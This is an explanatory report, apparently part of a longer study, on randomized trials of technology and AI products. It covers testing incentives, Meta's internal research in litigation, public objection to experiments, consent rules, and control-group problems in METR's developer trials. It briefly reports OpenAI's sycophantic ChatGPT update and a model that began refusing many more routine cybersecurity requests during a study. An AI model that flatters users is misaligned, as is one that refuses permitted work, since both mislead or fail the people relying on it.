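The review found that the more severe obstacles for organizations starting to experiment were cultural and organizational, and that technical infrastructure was not a significant hurdle. For instance, someone has to decide what the company is trying to improve, and that decision may fall to the board of directors. Technical difficulties came later, as the number of experiments grew. Bugs put some users in the wrong group, and others switch groups when they clear their browsing history.

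The papers in the review mostly come from organizations, many of them large, that succeeded in introducing experiments. Smaller firms have fewer users and less existing infrastructure, and those that gave up are unlikely to have written a paper about it. The review also covers research only up to 2019. Firms can now buy testing software, which should have lowered the technical barrier, but they still have to decide which harms to measure.

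A survey by Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes trials in public policy, points to the same obstacles outside the software industry. Respondents repeatedly mentioned a lack of expertise, and many said that senior managers and politicians did not understand how trials could help them.

### Careers tied to launches

In a company that doesn't routinely run tests, an employee whose promotion depends on launching a product has little reason to ask for a trial, because it can only delay or cancel the launch. Colson and colleagues note that bonuses often depend on an idea's success, and that the executive who had the idea may also commission the analysis.

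Companies that do test everything typically launch a feature if it shows a statistically significant improvement, but a worthless feature has about a 2.5% chance of passing such a test by luck. An engineer who tries forty worthless features can therefore expect to launch one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, analyse how a company should pay such employees. A bonus for every launch rewards luck. If employees instead receive a share of each feature's long-run value, they get their full share of the gains, but the company can't make them pay their full share of a large loss, so they may run experiments that are bad for the company.

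Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a launch bonus can belong in the best contract. In some conditions, employees would not gain from running worthwhile experiments without one. The bonus also avoids overpaying them when a feature is a great success. This result is theoretical, and the right mix depends on how good new features tend to be, so it doesn't show that any particular company's bonuses do more good than harm.

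Kessler (2026) presents evidence from Amazon in *Rewarding Noise*. Many product teams there test features on the same part of the site, and a separate team sets the launch rules. If product teams get credit for measured effects, they benefit from noise, because a measured effect is the true effect plus luck, and unlucky features never launch. A team can often earn more credit by spreading its customers over many small, imprecise tests than by running a few large, precise ones.

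One remedy is to discount each estimate according to how noisy it is:

score = average effect + σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (measured effect − average effect)

In this formula, σ is the spread of true effects among features and τ is the standard error of the test. Suppose the average effect is zero, σ is 1, and two tests each measure an effect of 4. The old approach would give both teams credit for 4. With the formula, the score is 3.2 if the test's standard error is 0.5 and 0.8 if it is 2.

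One part of Amazon's site started using scores of this kind during 2024. Kessler compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15% and the typical standard error by more than 30%. The true effects became more varied, which suggests teams were trying bolder ideas. Amazon launched fewer than half as many features, but Kessler estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable.

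Amazon changed its criteria for launching features at the same time, so the new scores may not be the only cause of the improvement. Another part of the site, which kept the old scoring, ran more tests with little change in their precision. That makes a company-wide trend a less likely explanation, but Amazon did not randomly choose which part would change, and Kessler acknowledges that other events, such as a reorganization, could have contributed.

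Although Kessler was not studying safety, the finding matters to anyone reassured by the thousands of A/B tests that technology companies run. A weak test of a harmful feature will often show no significant harm, and a team that wants to launch has no reason to look harder. Kessler's model also predicts that the problem gets worse as testing gets cheaper. When an extra test costs almost nothing, teams paid on raw results run as many as they can, on the least ambitious ideas. Better scoring would correct that, but it would not give teams a reason to care about harms that the company leaves out of the score.

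### When skipping a trial makes sense

Many decisions don't need a trial. A firm that buys a transcription tool its staff dislike will find out within weeks and can cancel the licence. A hospital whose screening programme resembles Sweden's could reasonably rely on the MASAI results instead of recruiting another 100,000 women. OpenAI was right to withdraw its sycophantic update without first randomizing the withdrawal.

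Chou and colleagues describe an "evidence ladder", with simulations and offline tests at the bottom, pilots and live experiments in the middle, and long-running holdback groups at the top. Few decisions need evidence from the top of the ladder. A company can also run a new model in shadow mode on live requests, as Penda did with its alerts. It can then compare the new model's safety with the current one's without delaying anything for a control group, but it can't learn how people would react to the new replies.

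What these cases have in common is that the organization would notice a mistake and wants to correct it, or already has good evidence. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, set out formally what changes when the loss falls on others. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or start with a limited group, and can withdraw it later. For each copy sold, the developer skips the test if

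users' expected net benefit ≥ the developer's own share of the expected harm

Skipping the test is best for society only if

users' expected net benefit ≥ the expected harm to everyone

If the expected harm is small enough, immediate release is best for both the developer and society. If the harm is larger, but not large enough for testing to benefit the developer, the developer skips a test that society needs. A developer who bears none of the harm never tests. Lawsuits can narrow the gap between the developer's interests and society's by making the developer pay for more of the damage.

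Harm to users is less clear-cut. If users can foresee the harm, they will pay less for the product, which gives the developer a reason to prevent it. Harm they can't foresee doesn't lower the price, so a paying customer who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot is in much the same position as an outsider.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, when the developer and society both want a test, the developer's test is too large because each additional user causes harm to others. Their argument therefore does not support bigger trials. They also assume that releasing the algorithm to enough people reveals its risks, which is optimistic for a limited release without a control group.

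They propose letting a regulator decide whether a developer must test before release, and then use the results to decide whether the product can be sold. They prefer this to taxing the harm because a developer who underestimates the risk will also underestimate the tax. But they measure society's interest by the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the developer's optimism is justified, a compulsory test delays a useful product without preventing any harm.

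## Legal exposure and public objection to experiments

Lawsuits give developers a reason to prevent harm, but they can also discourage them from measuring the harm their products cause. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other through a process called discovery. A company that runs an experiment therefore has to assume that its opponents in a future lawsuit may read the results.

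A finding that a product causes harm can help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the harm. New Mexico's public nuisance statute, for example, applies only to someone who acts "knowingly". The finding can also contradict what the company told the public, which supports a claim of deception. A company can attribute a correlation in its usage logs to confounding, but that defence doesn't work against a well-run randomized controlled trial.

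Running an experiment carries some legal risk even if the product is harmless. If a company tracks 20 independent measures of wellbeing and tests each at the conventional two-sided 5% significance threshold, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent harm by chance. Its lawyers could show a jury the other results, but they would probably prefer to avoid needing that defense.

### Project Mercury

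In 2019 Meta began Project Mercury, research into how its apps affect wellbeing, polarization and daily social life. In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people deactivated Facebook. The results became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The districts' lawyers cited internal documents in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), in which they ask a federal court in California to let the claims go to trial.

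According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work, published nothing and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee asked whether staying silent would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". The plaintiffs also say Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

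Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot for a larger project. According to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said Meta had designed the pilot to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel or report a change because they expect one. The pilot did not overcome them, and Meta stopped. In Stone's view, it showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

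This is a serious scientific objection. Even with random assignment, people know they have quit Facebook, and deactivation has no placebo. Someone who has read for years that social media causes depression may report feeling better after a week away, whatever the true effect. But a failed pilot leaves the size of the effect unknown, and a company that badly wanted to know could have tried another design. For example, it could have measured sleep or time with friends, or changed a feature for a random group without drawing attention to the change.

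The design alone doesn't show why Meta stopped. In November 2025 the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, so its opponents selected the quotations. The two news accounts don't report the sample size or whether people were randomly assigned to leave Facebook. If people chose for themselves, confounding would also be a problem.

Five years later, Meta's opponents were quoting the study in court. Whichever side is right, a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that Meta should never have run it.

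### Meta's research in the New Mexico judgment

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws repeatedly on Meta's internal research, though not on Project Mercury. In August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a public nuisance by harming young people's mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment and prevention. A jury had already set $375 million in penalties, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law.

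Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications were "addictive-like". In June 2019, Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A May 2020 presentation, based on nearly 80 of the company's product studies, described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because novelty and reward drive so much of their behaviour. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. The judge used such material to establish that Meta knew its design could hurt young users.

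The judgment doesn't describe any of these studies as a randomized trial of harm. A company that avoids trials but surveys its users and studies its logs will therefore still create documents that a court can use against it.

### The risk of not testing

The lack of conclusive evidence did not protect Meta. Its expert witnesses testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm, but the judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. That evidence included an analysis of a 2023 state survey by another expert, Zachary Ward, who estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media.

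Ward could adjust only for the confounding factors the survey had recorded. A large randomized test that found little or no harm would have been a much better answer than general doubts about causation. An opponent can evidently also criticize a company for the experiments it didn't run. Arvind Narayanan testified as an expert on social media algorithms that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments and could measure long-term value instead.

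Other litigants have made similar complaints. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes unredacted documents in which Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. More than two dozen state attorneys general accuse the company of promoting one measure of harmful experiences while suppressing an internal survey that conflicted with it, according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025). In 2026 a federal judge refused to decide the states' case in Meta's favour without a trial, but made no finding on the specific statements behind the deception claims because neither side had identified them (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*).

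The New Mexico ruling also covers Meta's AI chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers and others were not using them as intended. Biedscheid said Meta should reasonably have expected harmful use, and ordered it to prevent romantic or sexualized conversations between its chatbots and users under 18. On this reasoning, a chatbot company gets little credit for being unaware of a foreseeable harm if it did not look for it.

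A manager deciding whether to approve a trial probably still sees more risk in testing than in not testing. A plaintiff can quote an alarming result to a jury, but can only speculate about what a study nobody ran would have found. Insurance Journal notes that the school districts' allegations against the other platforms were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. This may be because Meta had studied its users more, though its conduct may also have been worse.

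A company faces the greatest legal risk when it finds harm in a trial and leaves the product unchanged. A company willing to fix the product can use the trial to limit the damage and show that it acted responsibly, but if the harmful feature is too profitable to give up, the trial mainly produces evidence for plaintiffs. Fear of lawsuits is therefore likely to deter trials of profitable features that may be harmful, which are the trials outsiders most need.

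Meta must maintain its data-access programmes for outside researchers, but Biedscheid did not order it to run experiments. University oversight boards will decide which researchers qualify and which methods are ethical. The access should make observational research easier, but only Meta can randomly vary its own features.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

A company can largely avoid expectation effects by not telling people about an experiment. Facebook didn't tell users about a study that caused an outcry in 2014. It picked users at random and changed which of their friends' posts it prioritized, to test whether emotions spread through social media. Uri Simonsohn, a professor at the Esade business school, says in Do Better's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that users who saw sadder posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and users who saw happier posts wrote more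 positive ones.

Commentators accused Facebook of treating its customers as guinea pigs. According to Simonsohn, several companies that had been running experiments with academics stopped doing so. The technology industry kept A/B testing, so some companies seem to have concluded that they should keep outsiders away from it.

Facebook had experimented on people without asking them and had deliberately made some of their feeds sadder. Critics could object to either, and researchers have since argued over which bothers people more.

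### Do people object to experiments or to what they test?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The first study described a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Participants gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges, 4.35 to putting them on posters, and 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

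The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other topics they tried, including genetic testing, retirement plans and self-driving cars, but not in basic income policy. Health professionals reacted much as laypeople did. In the four experiments where they classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about a randomized test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although nobody had asked the people affected by that policy either.

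Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Critical condition* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. In its six studies, people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. If they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

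*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains how Meyer and colleagues' results could arise without any dislike of experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%. The right comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable policies 3.44, so there was no sign of aversion to experiments.

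Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then applied the critics' test directly in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment.

| Scenario | Each person's lower-rated policy (average) | Experiment (average) | Objected only to the experiment | Ranked the experiment best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% | 37% |
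| Choice of blood pressure drug | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% | 59% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% | 23% |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% | 34% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% | 42% |

In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked least. This is a demanding test because someone who feels the same about all three options but answers a little carelessly will tend to rate one of the two policies below the experiment. Careless answers could also explain some of the 24% of people overall who objected only to the experiment, so the true share may be lower.

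The critics were right that the 2019 averages could not show aversion to experiments, but the retest found this aversion even in the genetic testing and retirement scenarios, where the critics' reanalysis had not. Their objections to the wording still apply. The hospital director in the experiment seems to withhold a cheap, life-saving reminder from some patients for no reason, and the doctor who tests two drugs appears unsure how to treat people. Dietvorst and colleagues had said in advance that asking everyone about all three options would not solve this problem.

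All these studies used short fictional scenarios, mostly with paid online participants, and they don't show whether anyone would stop using a product. Participants were also divided, with 44% ranking the experiment worst across the five scenarios and 37% ranking it best. In the drug scenario, where patients already got whichever drug the available doctor happened to favour, a majority preferred the trial.

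Organizations may overestimate public opposition to experiments. Dur, Non and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed a representative sample of Dutch voters and found strong support for policy experiments, especially among people without firm views on the policy. In a follow-up experiment (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024, working paper), researchers told politicians what voters thought of such experiments, and the politicians adjusted their own stated opinions to match. Fuller (2024), in *Experimentation more popular than you might think*, reports that people who run or study trials often cite the fear of seeming unfair as a barrier, but that the public understood the need for experiments better than expected. Support for government trials may not extend to tests by technology companies, but a manager who assumes that customers will object could easily be wrong.

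### Consent and research review

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human participants, applies to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that pays for a test to improve its own product usually falls outside the rule. Meyer and colleagues point out that even hospitals often class tests like the checklist example as "quality improvement", which needs neither ethics review nor consent under the federal rules.

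*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media companies don't ask users to consent to individual A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but recommends consent or a later explanation when a test is sensitive or deceptive. A test of whether a chatbot makes people lonelier would clearly be sensitive.

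Research review rules give companies a reason to keep experiments secret. University researchers generally need approval from a review board, so a company that works with them and plans to publish faces scrutiny it could avoid by running the same test alone.

Some companies rely on their terms of service for consent to experiments. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the social media platform TipTop randomly assigned 1% of its users to the treatment. These users had agreed to such tests when they opened their accounts but did not know they were in this one. This avoided expectation effects and the bias that arises when only volunteers take part. But this consent is weak, because someone who clicks through a page of terms has not considered any particular risk.

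A company could instead invite users to join a research panel and tell them that it will vary some features over the next year, including ones that might affect their mood, without saying which features or when. Members would consent to the experiment without knowing which version they had. The results would hold only for people willing to join, and members would still notice a change as obvious as losing the product altogether.

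The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements when a company tests a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, on people in real conditions before releasing it. The company must get a regulator's approval for its plan, register the test and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An ordinary A/B test of a general chatbot already on the market would not usually fall under these rules.

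The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled its testing rules to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. A company planning a test therefore needs to check the dates now in force.

### Launching to everyone or to half

A company that gives an untested feature to everyone exposes twice as many people to its risks as one that gives it to a random half, and learns less. *Terracotta* makes the same argument about schools, where a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment. Meyer (2019) argues in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* that organizations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment. If outsiders treat the full launch more leniently than the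 randomized one, they give companies a reason to choose the riskier option.

Research rules treat a full launch more leniently than an experiment. A launch isn't research, so no review board has to approve it and nobody has to consent. The AI Act favors full launches less. A company can release a high-risk system without asking each person affected, but once the relevant obligations apply, it must first meet requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight.

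Public objections to experiments are inconsistent. The publisher Pearson drew criticism for randomly assigning students at different schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Meyer and colleagues knew of no complaints about the earlier version, which showed no encouraging messages to any student. The test was useful because it found that students who saw no messages attempted more problems. By contrast, when OpenAI released its sycophantic ChatGPT update to everyone in April 2025, users complained about the flattery, not the A/B test that preceded it. This fits Simonsohn's view that people mind most about what a company does to them.

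Launching a feature to everyone does not obviously protect a company in court. New Mexico held Meta responsible for features that Meta had offered to all its users, and a wider launch usually leaves more people with a claim.

Some reasons for treating experiments more strictly are sound. A company that wants to learn something might give people a version it expects to be worse, as Facebook did with the sadder feeds. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists other objections, including that trials treat equal people unequally and may use them as a means to an end. Unequal treatment matters most when people compete. If a random half of the applicants for a job get an AI tool that improves their applications, the others are worse off than if nobody had it. Withholding a likely safeguard also needs a stronger justification than withholding a new feature.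 For most product changes, though, a company can follow Simonsohn's advice in Do Better to test only versions that users would accept outside an experiment and, if in doubt, to ask them first.

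## Why control groups break down as AI spreads

An organization that has dealt with the legal risks and public objections still has to find people who will go without AI throughout the trial. When Microsoft tested Copilot in 2022, most of its developers did not yet expect to have such a tool. By late 2025, some programmers were unwilling to do even half of their work without AI, which undermined METR's trial of the effects of newer tools.

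### METR's second trial

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The second trial began that August, and METR (2026) reports on 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, METR randomly assigned each task they submitted to allow or forbid AI, and the data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

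The results are changes in task time, so a negative figure means developers worked faster when they could use AI. For the returning developers, the change was −18%, with a confidence interval from −38% to +9%. A job that took them an hour without AI would take about 49 minutes with it, though the data are compatible with 37 to 65 minutes. For the newcomers, the change was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%, so the same job would take about 58 minutes. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

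The first trial found a 19% increase in time, while the returning developers later showed an 18% decrease. The difference is not a reliable measure of how much the tools had improved, because only ten of the original 16 developers came back. METR believes, mainly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

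### How each failure biased the result

Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. One developer from the first trial, who felt torn about coming back, told METR, "I really like using AI!" People who refuse for this reason expect the most from AI. If they are right, losing them makes the average time saving look smaller than it is. The pay cut probably deterred some developers too, though METR considers it a lesser cause. Its effect on the result is harder to predict, because developers who turn down $50 an hour could gain either more or less from AI than those who accept it.

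Those who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back the long task, the trial finds no saving.

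Developers made both choices before the random draw, so the comparison is still fair for the people and tasks that remained, but it leaves out the cases where AI may matter most.

Unfinished tasks are a different problem, because selectively abandoning tasks after random assignment makes the two sets of tasks less alike. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest ones, the recorded times without AI are too short, which again understates the time AI saves.

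Coding agents also made time hard to record, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 40 minutes in between, reporting 55 minutes makes AI look slower than it is, while reporting only 15 can make it look faster by leaving out any time lost in switching between jobs. Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, and these differences can bias the comparison in either direction.

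METR considered the unfinished tasks and timing problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks, and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers know where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it saved them time. The missing tasks would probably have shown larger savings, but developers' expectations are a poor guide to how much larger.

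*Cyborg evals* (2026), an essay on measuring people who work with AI, describes a bias in the opposite direction. Engineers who are used to AI may now be slower without it than they were before they had it. In the essay's hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours without AI in 2024 takes 20 today. If engineers have lost skill, the control group is slower than it would once have been, so a productivity trial would count that harm as a benefit of AI. Comparing current staff with and without AI is still right for a firm considering cancelling its licences, because the firm needs to know how those staff would cope. To find out what AI has done to their skills, it would need to compare them with similar people who never adopted AI.

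### When the control group uses AI anyway

People may also agree to go without AI and then use it privately, which researchers call contamination. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run human uplift studies. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews mostly reflect the experience of academics and independent researchers.

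If using AI has the same effect on everyone, and the control group's AI is as good as the treated group's, then

measured effect = (share of treated group using AI − share of control group using AI) × effect of using AI

Suppose AI saves ten minutes on a job. If 80% of the treated group and 40% of the control group use it, the treated group saves an average of eight minutes and the control group saves four. The trial measures a saving of four minutes, which is 40% of the true effect. To detect it, the researchers need about six times as many participants as they would if everyone followed the assignment. If use in the control group rises to 70%, the measured saving falls to one minute, and they need a hundred times as many participants as they would if everyone followed the assignment.

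Cui and colleagues divided the measured effect of Copilot by the difference in use between the groups. Doing the same here recovers the ten minutes but also multiplies the uncertainty, so it does not make up for a small sample.

Dilution is more dangerous in a trial of harm, because it makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of some harm by 30% among its users. If 80% of the treated group and 40% of the control group use it, the harm is 24% above its normal rate in the treated group and 12% above in the control group. The treated group's rate is then only about 11% higher than the control group's. This chatbot would pass a large enough trial that allowed a 20% increase, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

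Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, and offering an "amnesty" after the study so people could admit to using AI without penalty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Employees may reasonably object to that much surveillance, and it won't detect chatbot use on their own phones.

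Some interviewees would also remove people who broke the rules. This can bring confounding back, because the control group members who turn to AI may be the ones who are struggling most, and removing them makes the group look more capable than it was. Rewarding good performance makes participants try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

### Colleagues, expectations and novelty

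Even if everyone follows the rules, employees with AI may share its output with colleagues in the control group, which hides part of the effect. Spillovers can also exaggerate the effect, for example when developers with AI produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and those in the control group lose time to reviewing. Assigning whole teams to either group keeps most of these spillovers out of the comparison, but the trial then needs many more people.

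A chatbot has no placebo, because people can tell whether they are talking to one. Members of a control group may get discouraged and put in less effort, which makes AI look better, or work harder to show that they can manage without it, which makes AI look worse. Researchers can give them the same interface with the AI features switched off, and can hide from graders which group produced each piece of work. These steps take some extra design and grading time and prevent biased grading and differences in layout, but participants still know whether they have AI.

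How much expectation effects matter depends on what the trial is for. Employees will also know they have the tool after a real launch, so an employer may want the estimate to include the effect of their expectations. A study that asks people whether a chatbot has made them lonely or depressed is much more vulnerable to these effects. Meta raised this objection to its own study of people who quit Facebook.

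Novelty can also distort a trial's results. People may work harder while a tool is new, so an early gain can fade. But they also need time to learn, and the interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little out of AI at first and succeed with it six months later. A trial that lasts a few days could therefore overstate or understate AI's benefits, and it would almost certainly miss dependence or a gradual loss of skill.

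### Trials that outlast their models

Longer trials can measure slow effects, but the AI changes while they run. CGD calculated that the AI trials in economists' registries are planned to last 11.3 months on average, enough time for more than three generations of leading models, and publication takes even longer.

A model can also change without getting a new name. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was preparing a cybersecurity study when a model that had run code and installed tools when asked began refusing many more requests. If an update reaches all participants at once, the two groups remain comparable, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the treated group get different treatments.

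Researchers can avoid this by keeping the model version fixed, but they then depend on the developer to keep it available and unchanged. In a long trial, a fixed version also falls behind what anyone can get elsewhere. CGD gives the example of economists who build a farming adviser on an existing model and then have to compete with a better general-purpose model released during the trial. A farmer in the control group with an ordinary phone could end up with better AI than a farmer in the treated group.

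Critics see this as a reason to run fewer such trials. CGD warns of a wave of one-off trials in poorer countries whose results are out of date before anyone can read them. If a reviewer asks for a test of another model, researchers have to recruit new people, whereas they can simply rerun a benchmark.

The objection that trials describe old models is strong when a trial measures how much AI helps with a task. METR's figure for early 2025 was out of date within about a year. The objection is weaker for harms that depend mostly on how people use a product. For example, students who copy answers from a better model still haven't worked out the answers themselves. And if a company doesn't run a trial, its surveys and incident reports will also describe old models, but without random assignment.

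### What the remedies cost

METR is considering six other ways to study developers. It describes only some of their drawbacks, and the table adds the most obvious ones METR leaves out.

| Approach | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people join and follow the rules | Higher wages; slow effects don't appear |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers can't hold tasks back | The task may be unlike their usual work |
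| Each developer uses AI for every task or for none | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse to join; lower statistical power |
| Records of how developers use AI | Covers people who won't work without it | No random assignment, so confounding returns |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Can include enthusiastic users | People misjudge how long work would have taken without AI |
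| Tests of agents working alone | Nobody has to give up AI | No direct measure of how AI affects people's work |

Only the first three keep a randomly chosen group without AI. Higher pay is the most direct remedy, and it may be affordable. If METR's 800 tasks had taken two hours each on average, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would have added $160,000. But higher pay would not make people willing to give up AI for a year, which a study of dependence might require.

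*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and advises researchers without better information to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With the conventional 80% statistical power, a trial then needs about 170 to 300 people in each group. If 80% of the treated group and 40% of the control group use AI, it needs about 1,000 to 1,900 in each group. Half of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 or fewer participants in total.

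Under the guidelines, researchers should also measure people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, watch for uneven dropout during the trial, and offer the control group access afterwards. Watching for dropout would have helped reveal that developers in METR's trial were abandoning tasks, but it would not have recovered the missing results. There are 33 guidelines, and they depend on one another so heavily that a small team can't follow only the least demanding ones. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research.

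### Comparing two versions of AI

A trial that compares two versions of AI avoids many of these problems, because nobody has to go without AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not hold tasks back, and because METR counted only active working time, it did not have to decide how to record the hours when an agent was running alone. However, a single task is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

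*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that such a comparison would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, based on 50 tasks of about an hour each. The post also suggests having two or three engineers attempt each task, which would cost more. The easiest tasks to grade are also the ones that AI companies have most reason to train their models on, so the results may exaggerate the improvement in everyday work. The tasks also go out of date. According to the post, engineers spent a lot of time building basic parts of web pages by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated the job.

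CGD suggests adding a third group that uses a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones, to show what would happen in a large programme with a limited budget. A third group could also help as results go out of date. If an effect grows steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, researchers have some basis for predicting the next model's effect, although a new feature such as voice could make the prediction wrong.

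Comparing versions is especially easy for chatbot companies, because their A/B tests already do it and would only need to record harms as well as ratings and return visits. But these comparisons can't detect harm that both versions cause equally, so OpenAI's comparison of its sycophantic update with the previous model would have missed any such harm. If three successive updates each reduce the rate of some harm by 10%, the rate falls to 73% of where it started, but the company still doesn't know whether its first version had doubled users' risk or left it unchanged. To find out, researchers would need a group without a chatbot. They could recruit people who have never used one, but the results might not apply to heavy users, who cause the most concern.

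## How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

A trial can keep its control group intact and still miss a harm because too few people suffer it. Researchers therefore work out in advance how many users they need. For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, the usual formula is

users per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

An arm is one of the trial's two groups. p1 is the share of the control group with the outcome, and p2 is the share of the treated group that would have it if the treatment had the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary from person to person. The formula divides by the square of the difference between p1 and p2, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, as Liu (2023) explains in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building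 Early-Stage Digital Experimentation*.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. If the treatment does nothing, 5% of trials will show a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size.

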